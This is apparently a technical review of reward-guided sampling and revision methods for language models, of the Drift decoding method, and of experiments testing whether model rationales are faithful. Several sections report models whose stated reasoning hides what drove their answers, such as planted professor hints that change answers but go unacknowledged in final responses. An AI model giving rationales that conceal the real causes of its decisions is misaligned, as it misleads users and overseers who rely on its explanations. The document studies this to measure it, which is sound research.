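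Giannone and colleagues flatten the resampling probabilities when the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or less, then gradually restore them later in the generated text. On the AIME mathematics competition, averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 problems from 19.8% to 25.1% but lowered it on the 2024 problems from 21.6% to 21.0%. Each year's competition has only 30 problems.

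None of these methods changes words that a particle already contains. For that, the program needs a revision step.

### Revising with Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis–Hastings revision starts from a text and repeatedly proposes a changed version. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, works as follows:

1. Choose a position in the current text *y* uniformly at random.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the base model write a new ending, which gives a text *y*′.
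3. Accept *y*′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

4. If the program rejects *y*′, keep *y*. In either case, record the current text and repeat.

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in *y*. The base model's probabilities cancel because the new ending comes from the base model. The length ratio remains because each position is less likely to be selected in a longer text.

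Suppose the current rationale has 40 tokens and a reward of −1, and the revised one has 50 tokens and a reward of −2. With β = 1, the program accepts the revision with probability exp(−1) × 40/50, or 29%. It always accepts the reverse change. To sample, the program must accept some worse rationales, because if it accepted only improvements, it would climb towards a high reward and stay there.

Over many revisions, the recorded texts approach the target distribution. The method needs no access to logits or weights, so it can work with a commercial model whose interface supports continuing a given partial text.

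The drawback is that successive texts are similar. In a 300-token rationale, a revision can resample the first token only if the randomly chosen position is the first, so after 100 revisions there is only a 28% chance that the first token has been resampled. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, instead restart near positions where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs several chains of revisions in parallel. Some chains sample from a flatter distribution to explore more freely, and the algorithm periodically proposes swapping texts between chains.

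Both papers build on *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which revises text without using a reward. It aims to sample from the base model's distribution raised to a power, which favours text that is already likely under the model. The benefit is uncertain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and got 10.0% accuracy, the same as with ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but greedy decoding reached 13.3%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1% across these problems. Favouring likely text could similarly lead to more stock phrases in rationales, because those are likely too.

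Revision can also restore the diversity lost in sequential Monte Carlo. After resampling, the program proposes changes to the duplicates and accepts or rejects them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule for the current intermediate target. Some of the copies then differ again, while the distribution they represent stays the same. Statisticians call this combination resample–move.

### What the benchmarks compared

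In April 2026, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues at LinkedIn tested their resample–move sampler with selective lookahead on three 7-billion-parameter models. The sampler used 16 particles and two trial continuations per lookahead estimate. Blocks were 512 tokens long for mathematics and science questions and 64 for programming. The sampler had two chances to revise each low-scoring duplicate. The following accuracies are for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

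| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, prefix-only | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with lookahead and revision | 79.0% | 87.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the last MATH500 figure as 78.4%, a small discrepancy that does not affect the ranking.

The comparison with best-of-N is less informative than it looks because best-of-N ranked texts by their likelihood under the base model, without using the reward. On HumanEval, the reward came largely from running unit tests, which are also used to grade solutions. Best-of-N with the same reward could have selected working solutions and might have scored much higher than 60.9%.

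The comparison with the prefix-only sampler is closer, since that sampler used the same rewards, block sizes and number of particles. However, it lacked both lookahead and revision, so the gains of 8.0 and 9.1 points do not show what either contributed alone. The full method also generates more text for the same number of particles. On 82 HumanEval tasks, the prefix-only sampler stopped improving at 16 particles, where it solved about 73%. The full method reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per task.

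Puri and colleagues compared sampling and search more fairly, because they gave every method the same reward model and a budget of 64 generations. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B solved 46.6% of problems with best-of-N, 52.8% with DVTS and 59.6% with particle filtering. The results were much closer for the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 83.0%, 85.4% and 87.0%.

Sampling does not always outperform search. Giannone and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on 128 of the MATH500 problems, and beam search solved 62.5% of them, compared with 60.2% for ordinary particle filtering, a difference of three problems. Their particle filtering also ended by picking the solution with the highest reward, so the results compare ways to explore partial texts and provide little evidence about the value of returning a sample.

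Faria and Smith compared QAlign, a revision method, with best-of-N on five benchmarks, using 1,024 texts per question. QAlign averaged 67.1% and best-of-N 53.5%. A majority vote among ordinary samples, which uses no reward, averaged 62.3%. Since QAlign also ends with a vote or a choice of the most representative text, much of its lead over best-of-N probably comes from that final step.

These experiments measured correctness or obedience to instructions, and none tested whether a rationale reflected what the answer depended on. They show that one algorithm can find correct answers more efficiently than another, which may or may not carry over to finding faithful rationales.

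### Block size, number of particles and cost

The block size should depend on how early in a text the reward becomes informative. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used long blocks for mathematics because their process reward models needed more reasoning to score it meaningfully. A grader's rationale may be only 60 tokens long. With 512-token blocks, the program would finish every rationale before it could resample, and sequential Monte Carlo would reduce to importance sampling. A sentence is a sensible block for such short texts.

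The number of particles should depend on how rare good openings are. When 20% of openings are specific, 16 particles have a 97% chance of including at least one. When only 5% are, the chance is 56%, and reaching 95% takes 59 particles. Improving the proposal may then take less compute than adding particles. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the trade-off between drawing from the base model, which is easy but may require very many particles in the worst case, and using a better proposal, which is harder to compute.

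Puri and colleagues divided a fixed compute budget between the number of particles and the number of successive runs, each building on the last. Configurations with more particles usually did better. Larger budgets can increase the harm from a flawed reward, especially with best-of-N.

The table below compares the computation each method needs for rationales of equal length, with four blocks each. Beam search uses 16 candidates per block, tree search runs 16 simulations, and Metropolis–Hastings makes 16 revisions.

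| Algorithm | Aim | Text generated, in full rationales | Reward evaluations | Can run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Highest score | 16 | 16 | Fully |
| Importance sampling | Sample | 16 | 16 | Fully |
| Reward-scored beam search | Highest score | 16 | 64 | Within each block |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Sample | 16 | 64 | Within each block |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Highest score | Up to 16 | 16 | Partly |
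| Metropolis–Hastings revision | Sample | About 9 | 17 | Only across separate chains |

Sequential Monte Carlo generates no more text than best-of-N if the program caches the model's computations for shared prefixes, as Lew and colleagues do. Evaluating the reward can take more compute than generating the text. Puri and colleagues warn that running a separate reward model often adds considerable delay, and a reward that reruns the grader on changed inputs would add more.

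Lookahead and revision also generate extra text. In the LinkedIn algorithm, each attempted revision requires a new block, two trial continuations of the old version and two of the new one. If each trial is one block long, that makes five blocks per attempt and ten for a duplicate that gets two attempts, so it is important to restrict revision to low-scoring duplicates. Giannone and colleagues use a form of lookahead that needs less computation because it generates and scores only one further step per particle. With it, they matched their own results on the 2024 AIME using a quarter to a half as many particles.

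To avoid changing the grades of a grader that answers before giving its rationale, the program should draw the grade from the base model, hold it fixed, and apply the sampling or search algorithm only to the rationale.

These settings still need testing on the task itself. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies simple criteria that predict how closely samples from sequential Monte Carlo match the target distribution, but they did not necessarily predict the accuracy of the final answers. A school choosing between 8 and 32 particles should therefore compare the resulting rationales on scripts where it knows what caused the grade.

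## How Drift works, step by step

Drift combines three models. A base model writes a label, such as a grade, followed by a rationale. A classifier determines which label the base model writes, and an expert model scores the rationale. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as sequential Monte Carlo with lookahead, but their printed algorithm is simpler, and the paper leaves open several details that anyone rebuilding Drift has to settle.

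### The motive

Drift starts from the contrast between the two biology graders. The base model wrote vague rationales, while the expert's rationale changed when a key passage was removed from the student's answer. Li and colleagues attribute the vagueness to general patterns learned in pretraining, which lead a model to favour generic terms over the details of its input. They doubt that instruction tuning fixes this, and cite a comparison over 1,000 examples in which 92.2% of tokens overlapped between tuned models and their untuned originals. That is weak evidence about rationales, because changing a few words can make a vague rationale specific.

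The motive also depends on equating faithfulness with sensitivity to the input, but the two can differ, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The test inserted the word "frugally" at the start of the premise "Requires free registration", with the hypothesis "Does not require free registration". The base model ignored the new word and wrongly answered that the premise entails the hypothesis. Drift answered "contradiction", and its rationale mentioned "frugally", which Li and colleagues count in its favour. But the sentences contradict each other with or without that word, so the word may not have influenced Drift's answer, and a faithful rationale could leave it out.

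### Components and settings

Li and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, the model grades short exam answers from the ASAP dataset on a scale from 0 to 3. In the second, natural language inference (NLI), it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it answers multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

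| Task | Classifier | Expert model | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student answers | DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on ASAP | Llama model fine-tuned on grading rationales written by GPT-4 | 100 |
| NLI | BART, fine-tuned on several NLI datasets | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on NLI examples with explanations | 30 |
| TruthfulQA | Truth judge based on Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, trained on TruthfulQA | 30 |

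For student answers they also tried a second expert, Einstein-v2-7B, a Mistral model trained on science questions but never on grading.

The base model is either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (Llama 3 in the main text, Llama 3.1 in the appendix). The base and expert models run with 8-bit weights to save memory, and the classifier runs at full precision. The program keeps at most 10 particles and expands each with a "beam factor" of 3. Everything ran on one 40 GB A100 graphics card, in batches of 64, with a random seed of 42.

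The grading prompt contains the question, the key elements of a good answer, the marking scheme and the student's answer. The model must give the score first and then the rationale. Li and colleagues chose this order because a long rationale could otherwise use up the token limit before the model reached the score.

### Choosing the label

Let *V* be the vocabulary, *C* the set of label words and $c_0$ the classifier's choice. Before the base model writes its first token, the program removes every label except $c_0$:

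$$V' = V \setminus (C \setminus \{c_0\})$$

It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

$$\pi'(v) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in V'} p(u \mid x)} \quad \text{for } v \in V'$$

Each candidate draws its first token from this distribution, and the restriction doesn't apply to later tokens. Suppose there are three possible grades and the classifier chooses 2. The probabilities in this example are invented.

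| First token | Base model | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The restriction removes the wrong labels but leaves every token that is not a label, so a third of the candidates in this example would not begin with a grade. In one of the paper's examples, the base model awarded an answer 4 points on a question worth at most 3, though Drift gave it the correct score of 0. If *C* contains only the valid scores, the restriction would not remove "4", because it is not a label. A safer version would keep only $c_0$, which amounts to inserting the classifier's label into the text.

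Typing in the label would also help when the label is longer than one token. A word such as "contradiction" may take several tokens, and a TruthfulQA option can be a whole sentence, so restricting the first token does not determine the rest. Li and colleagues suspect that multi-token labels are why the classifier's restriction, used without the expert, hurt accuracy on NLI and TruthfulQA.

They would have preferred a softer rule that weighed the classifier's choice against the base model's probabilities. In their trials, though, this made predictions less certain and lowered both accuracy and measured faithfulness.

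Drift leaves out the weighting that Lew and colleagues use to correct for blocked tokens. This is harmless here because all candidates start from the same prompt and so have the same remaining probability, 0.30 in the example.

An appendix to the paper tries to prove that pruning one branch of a search can reverse the order of two others. The proof assumes that a branch's total number of successful simulations can fall as the program runs more of them, which is impossible for a running total. In any case, renormalisation preserves the ratio between any two remaining tokens. The grade "2" was twice as likely as "anything else" before the restriction and remains so after it.

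### Scoring the rationale

The base model next extends each of *K* candidates one token at a time. After each token *i*, the expert gives candidate *k* a score $\alpha_i^k$. Once the candidates are complete, at length *t*, the program returns the one with the highest average score:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i^k$$

The expert also scores the first token, which is normally the label, so it can penalize a candidate that begins with something else.

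The paper does not define the score exactly. The pseudocode passes the whole text so far to the expert, but the prose has the expert evaluate only the latest pair of tokens. Neither specifies whether the score is a probability or its logarithm. To see whether this matters, we can compare two candidates that both begin with the classifier's grade, treating each word as one token and again using invented probabilities for the expert.

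| Token | Vague candidate | Expert's probability | Specific candidate | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | shows | 0.40 | explains | 0.70 |
| 3 | some | 0.40 | exocytosis | 0.10 |
| 4 | understanding | 0.50 | correctly | 0.80 |

Three reasonable definitions of the score give different results:

| What the program averages | Vague | Specific | Returned |
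|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each new token | 0.53 | 0.60 | Specific |
| Log-probability of each new token | −0.69 | −0.78 | Vague |
| Probability of the whole text so far | 0.33 | 0.37 | Specific |

The log-probability is the standard choice, but it heavily penalizes a single unlikely word, here "exocytosis", which is the detail Drift is supposed to bring out. Averaging the probability of the whole text so far gives early words more weight, because the first token enters all four scores and the last token enters only one.

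### Combining models with different vocabularies

The base and expert models may split text into tokens differently. Drift handles this by converting the candidate after every new token:

1. The base model appends a token.
2. The program turns the candidate back into ordinary text.
3. The expert's tokeniser splits that text into the expert's own tokens.
4. The expert scores the result.

This lets a Mistral expert guide a Llama base model. It also rules out comparing the two models' probabilities token by token, because they split text into tokens differently. For example, the base model might write "exocytosis" as "exo" and "cytosis", while the expert treats it as one token. After "exo", the expert would be scoring a fragment it may rarely encounter. After "cytosis", the single token for the full word would replace that fragment.

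The paper does not discuss such fragments. One remedy is to let $Q_i$ be the expert's log-probability for the whole text after *i* base-model tokens, and to define the score as the change:

$$\alpha_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

A single score can still look odd, and may even be positive when a fragment turns into a familiar word. These oddities cancel by the end because the scores add up to the expert's log-probability for the finished text. Another remedy is to score only at the ends of words.

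### Whether Drift resamples

The printed algorithm has no resampling step, so all *K* candidates continue to the end, and the expert's scores don't affect what the base model writes. If the candidates are independent samples, this is best-of-N with the expert's average score as the reward.

A comment in the pseudocode describes the base model as using beam search, but the line beside it samples each token. With beam search, the base model's probabilities would determine which partial texts are kept, and the expert would only rank those. That would be a poor way to find specific rationales if the base model assigns higher probability to generic ones.

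The settings, ten particles and a beam factor of 3, suggest yet another procedure. The printed algorithm has only *K*, not separate inputs for particles and beam factor, but the settings match the inputs of hfppl's *smc_steer*, a function written for the sampler of Lew and colleagues, which resamples at every token. In the documentation of LLaMPPL, the library's current name, these inputs are the "number of particles N, and beam factor K", and the example sets the second to 3. Li and colleagues may well have used this library or something similar in their experiments, though matching terms do not prove it. They say their code is in the GitHub repository lijiazheng99/drift, which is a better guide than the pseudocode for reproducing their figures.

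| Version of Drift | What decides which partial texts survive | What the expert's scores do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, as in the pseudocode | Nothing, since all continue | Choose among finished texts |
| Beam search, as in the comment | The base model's probabilities | Choose among finished texts |
| Resampling, as the settings suggest | Weights based on the expert's scores | Steer generation and perhaps the final choice |

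With 10 particles and a beam factor of 3, *smc_steer* would produce 30 extensions at each token and cut them back to 10. As a smaller example, suppose two particles, extended three times each, give six partial texts with normalised weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The program finds a number *c* such that the values *c* × weight, each capped at 1, add up to 2, the number of texts to keep. Here *c* = 2. The heaviest text reaches the cap, so the program always keeps it. It then draws one of the other five, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives that text a weight of 1/*c* = 0.5. A text that started with a weight of 0.2 has a 0.4 chance of being kept with a weight of 0.5, so its average weight is still 0.2.

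This elaborate scheme may not be worth copying. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) compared it with ordinary resampling on only one task, turning questions into database queries. With 5 particles and a beam factor of 3, the scheme considered 15 extensions at a time but did slightly worse than ordinary resampling with 10 particles.

The resampling version also needs a potential for each token. Using the expert's probability directly would make the target proportional to the product of the base model's and the expert's probabilities, as Lew and colleagues do to find text likely under several prompts. But every extra token multiplies the potential by a number no greater than one, which favours short rationales. To keep Drift's length-neutral average, the program can instead use the average score so far as the provisional reward in the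 step potentials described earlier. It then also needs a value for β, which Drift does not have.

### Whether the expert looks ahead

Li and colleagues say that their rationale reward accounts for how plausible future tokens are, but in the pseudocode the expert receives only the text already written. A true lookahead value, such as the one Zhao and colleagues estimate, also depends on what may come next. In the earlier example, that value strongly favoured the specific opening over the generic one. An expert given only the openings could easily rank the generic one higher, because "The student shows some understanding" is a likely start to almost any report.

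The choice among finished candidates does take later tokens into account, since an opening is kept if the text that followed it scored well. The paper compares this step to the trial runs in Monte Carlo tree search. But the base model has finished writing before the choice is made, so the scores cannot guide it towards better openings.

According to one sentence in the appendix, the program calculates rewards from samples drawn from the expert. This could mean that the expert generates possible continuations, a kind of lookahead, although the paper never explains how such samples would become a score. Lookahead also seems unlikely because Drift took only about a third longer than ordinary beam search, and generating continuations after every token would normally add far more time.

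The abstract's term for the expert, "domain-specific proposal distribution", is similarly misleading, because Drift draws its tokens from the base model. The expert can reward a candidate that mentions exocytosis, but if no candidate does, the rationale that Drift returns won't mention it either.

Li and colleagues prefer their framework to Monte Carlo tree search because tree search needs compute-heavy simulations and a hand-tuned balance between exploring new branches and exploiting good ones. The algorithm printed in the paper needs neither, but best-of-N also avoids both.

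### Whose decision the rationale explains

According to the abstract, Drift's rationales are more faithful to "model decisions", but Drift has three models: a classifier, a base model and an expert. Suppose the classifier deducts a point for the misspelling "disolves". The base model receives only the grade of 1 and has to justify it from the marking scheme, and the expert favours the candidate most similar to the rationales it was trained on. A rationale that mentioned the misspelling would therefore match the classifier's reason only by chance.

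The rationale might still describe the base model's own reasons when that model would have chosen the same label. But on some exam questions, the classifier and the base model must have disagreed on most answers. On the first question, the classifier graded 85% of answers correctly and the base model 28%, so on at least 57% of answers the classifier was right and the base model was wrong.

*Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes Drift's two rewards as accuracy and faithfulness, but neither compares the rationale with the cause of the label.

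Tapwal and colleagues studied language models that judge summaries. In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and cannot edit them afterwards. It then assigns scores from those notes alone, so the evidence directly informs the decision. A biology grader built this way would use one model to produce both the evidence and the grade.

Alon et al. (2026) keep the explanation separate but tie it to the model's own decision. They first estimate how much each input token contributed to the decision, then use this map to adjust the model's attention as it writes the explanation. Like Drift, the method needs no training. Adapting it to Drift would require a map of what influenced the classifier, because the classifier makes the decision.

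A simpler change would be to keep Drift's three models and add the reward for behaviour on changed inputs, rerunning the DeBERTa classifier instead of the base model. The classifier is small compared with the base model, so this would take relatively little compute, but nobody has yet tried it with Drift.

### Open-ended answers

The program can remove the wrong labels only if it can list them. For mathematics problems, where the answer could be any number, Li and colleagues propose a softer rule. The expert's most probable answer, *M*, has probability $w_1$, and its second most probable answer has probability $w_2$. The program multiplies the base model's probability for *M* by $w_1/w_2$ and renormalises.

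For example, if the expert gives its first two choices probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the multiplier is 3. If the base model gave *M* a probability of 0.2, the multiplier would raise it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.43. The multiplier grows as the second choice becomes less likely, and as that choice's probability approaches zero, the program in effect forces *M* just as it forces a label.

The ratio doesn't reflect how confident the expert is overall. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a multiplier of 2, and so do 0.02 and 0.01, although in the second case the expert is almost certainly wrong. Such low probabilities could be common when there are unlimited possible answers. Numbers may also take several tokens, so the program would have to apply the multiplier to whole answers instead of single tokens.

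Li and colleagues have not tested this extension. Their experience with softer rules for labels is a reason for caution. So is the order of the output, because a model that states its answer to a mathematics problem first cannot use written working to reach it.

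## Testing whether the rationales are faithful

Testing whether a rationale is faithful takes separate experiments, because a high reward shows only that the rationale meets the reward function's criteria. In these experiments, the experimenter changes one thing, such as a word in the input or a step in the reasoning, and checks whether the answer and the rationale respond as they would if the rationale were faithful.

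### Editing the input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert words into the input:

1. Run the model on the original input and record its answer.
2. Insert one or more words and run the model again.
3. Keep the case if the answer changes.
4. Count the new rationale as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model judged the pair neutral. With "suit" changed to "blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person".

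The researchers tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words from a trained editing model. For 31% to 59% of test questions, depending on the model and dataset, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. Because one failure among several attempts was enough to count, trying more words would probably raise these figures, and they are not estimates of how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

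Passing proves little, because a rationale that repeats the whole input can never fail. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore also check that rationales leave out words that had little effect. They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*):

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

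For example, calling some horses "joyous" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a distance of 0.70. The score is the correlation, over many such insertions, between this distance and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word.

Suppose a school inserts four words, one at a time, into answers for the biology grader. The distances are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and only the first two words change the grade.

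| Words the rationales mention | Insertion test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Pass | Undefined, because mentions never vary |
| First and second | Pass | 0.98 |
| First and third | Fail on the second word | 0.20 |

The two scores can rank results in opposite orders. When Llama-2-70B answered before explaining, its explanations omitted the decisive word in 24.1% of cases on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and in 29.3% on natural language inference (NLI). ECQA looks better by that measure, but its correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for NLI. The ECQA explanations repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

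Both scores measure only whether a word appears. A rationale that says "disolves" had no effect on the grade would count as mentioning it, even if the student lost a point for the misspelling.

Atanasova and colleagues also build a new input from the stated reasons and check whether the answer stays the same. In one example, a model had judged a pair of sentences neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", so its stated reason was not enough to produce its original answer. On a commonsense task, 23% to 40% of explanations failed this test. A school could test the grader the same way, by submitting the rationale's summary of the student's answer in place of the answer and checking whether the grade stays the same.

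### Planting a cue

The planted-cue test is a more controlled kind of input edit, because the experimenter knows in advance which answer the cue favours. Suppose the biology grader marks 100 scripts twice, the second time with a line saying that a professor would give 0 points. If 30 grades change to 0 and the rationales for 12 of them acknowledge the professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate is 12/30, or 40%. The rate excludes the other 70 scripts.

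This denominator makes models hard to compare. In Young's study, the share of answers that switched to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% across models, so the models' acknowledgement rates are calculated on partly different sets of questions.

The result also depends on which text counts as the rationale. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements of the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a student who sees only that model's final comment would learn nothing about the cue.

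The choice of judge matters as much. Young's main judge, a language model, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases where a supposed professor's opinion changed the answer. The other classifier, which accepted certain key phrases immediately and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, found it in 97.3%. The professor hint therefore had the second-lowest acknowledgement rate of five hint types by the first method and the highest by the second.

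### Cutting the rationale short

When the rationale comes before the answer, removing part of the rationale can test whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off each chain of thought before the first sentence and after each sentence, and had a 175-billion-parameter model answer from what remained. They measured how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain.

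The score is the area above the resulting curve. Suppose the biology grader writes four sentences, and its grade after zero, one, two, three and four sentences matches the final one in 40%, 50%, 80%, 100% and 100% of cases. Joining the points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.25 above the curve. A score of zero would mean the rationale never changed the answer.

In a related test, another model rewrites one sentence of the chain of thought to contain an error, and the tested model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

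| Task | Score from cutting | Score from adding mistakes | Accuracy gained from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

A model can rely on a rationale that does not help it. For example, LogiQA has the second-highest faithfulness scores of the eight tasks tested, although chain-of-thought reasoning barely improved accuracy on it.

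If a mistake in the rationale changes the answer, the answer depends on the rationale, but perhaps mostly on its explicit statement of the answer, as Garcia found with ready-made solutions. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the rationale, or it may have corrected the mistake.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways the chain of thought might raise accuracy other than through its stated reasoning. Replacing the chain with dots brought no gain in accuracy over having no chain, so extra computing time alone did not explain the chain's benefit. This may not hold for newer models, some of which do benefit from meaningless filler. Rewording the chain left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

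All of these tests are useless for a grader that answers before writing its rationale, as Drift does, because the score is zero by design. Editing the input can still test whether such a grader's rationale is an accurate report.

### Tracing influence along the chain

A change of answer is a coarse measure, since a step can matter without tipping the balance. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead measure the model's confidence. The margin *m* is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The program corrupts one step, deletes everything after it, and computes

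$$100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

The score is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. To make models comparable, the paper first divides both margins by the typical spread of the model's logits, but that constant cancels in the formula.

The researchers used 100 problems per task, including school mathematics (GSM8K) and artificial logic (ProntoQA), and kept only those the model had answered correctly.

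| Model | GSM8K score | Most influential step, of 8 | ProntoQA score | Most influential step, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 6 | 20.6 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 5 | 84.3 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | 6 | −52.5 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, at a "reasoning horizon", and that later steps contribute little. But in their own results the peak falls anywhere from 62% to 100% of the way through, and for two of the three models on ProntoQA it is the last step.

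The design also makes the decline hard to interpret. A low score for step 7 could mean that the model ignores that step, or that the first six steps were already enough, as the researchers acknowledge. Corrupting one step and keeping the later ones would avoid this problem, although a later step might restate the correct value.

Gemma answered 99% of the ProntoQA problems correctly, and damaging its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer. Its score of −52.5 suggests that the written steps affected the answer by making the model less sure of it, since reasoning with no influence would score near zero. Ye and colleagues instead read the result as a sign that the reasoning is a rationalisation with no causal role.

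In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare the apparent logic of a chain of thought with what the model relies on. They use a strong language model to map which earlier steps each step needs, then measure how much the tested model's predictions depend on those steps and how much on other earlier text. The unfaithfulness score is the share of the total dependence that falls on the other text. For example, if the dependence is 0.8 units on the needed steps and 0.2 on the other text, the score is 20%.

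To check the score, they gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer with an expert's endorsement and told it not to mention this information. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. The increase is in the expected direction, but the score also rises with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.80 for this model. A decoder that makes the model more certain might therefore lower the score without making the rationale more faithful.

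### Comparing internal features

Another approach is to look for the same internal processing with and without the rationale. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks down a model's internal activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or style. The test has four steps:

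1. Run the model on the question alone, and again with its rationale.
2. List the features active in both runs at the position where the model gives its answer.
3. Subtract those features from the question-only run.
4. Record how far the probability of the answer falls.

The score is the drop in probability, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.25 gives a score of 0.55. The researchers used five models and four datasets, and scored only questions on which both runs gave the same answer. Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active features did.

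Overlap alone predicted influence poorly. When overlap was above the median, the fall in probability was also above the median 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The score also varies by layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

A high score shows that the answer depends on features that are also active when the rationale is present, but not that the rationale describes them. In the biology grader, a feature that detects misspellings could be active in both runs, because both include the student's answer. Removing that feature might change the grade and produce a high score even if the rationale discussed only exocytosis. Wang and colleagues found that influential shared features did not always appear in the rationale's words.

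### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based on a model's inputs and outputs measure whether its outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful. They consider this consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree.

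They support the argument by running the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. The tests often gave different results for the same model and data, which would be surprising if they all measured the same property.

Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, hides random parts of the input to estimate how much each token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. If "disolves" contributed heavily to a grade but hardly to the rationale, the score would be low. They say that CC-SHAP too measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's internal workings.

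Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that an input edit does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If correcting a spelling changes the grade, the grade depended on the spelling in that context, and a rationale either reflects that dependence or does not. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee accuracy. An earlier method for detecting what a model "knows" from its activations often picked up unrelated features.

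For the biology grader, the reply seems partly right. A teacher wants to know why the student lost a point, and editing the input can show this without an account of the model's circuits. But it cannot confirm a claim about process, such as "I first checked endocytosis and then exocytosis", so the objection still holds for claims of that kind.

The disagreement between tests has practical consequences. The table shows what different studies concluded about whether larger models are more faithful.

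| Study | What it measured | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Dependence of the answer on the chain | Less faithful on most tasks |
| Siegel and colleagues, 2025 | Mentions of influential input edits, in 75 models | More faithful |
| Young | Acknowledgement of hints, in 12 models | No clear relationship |
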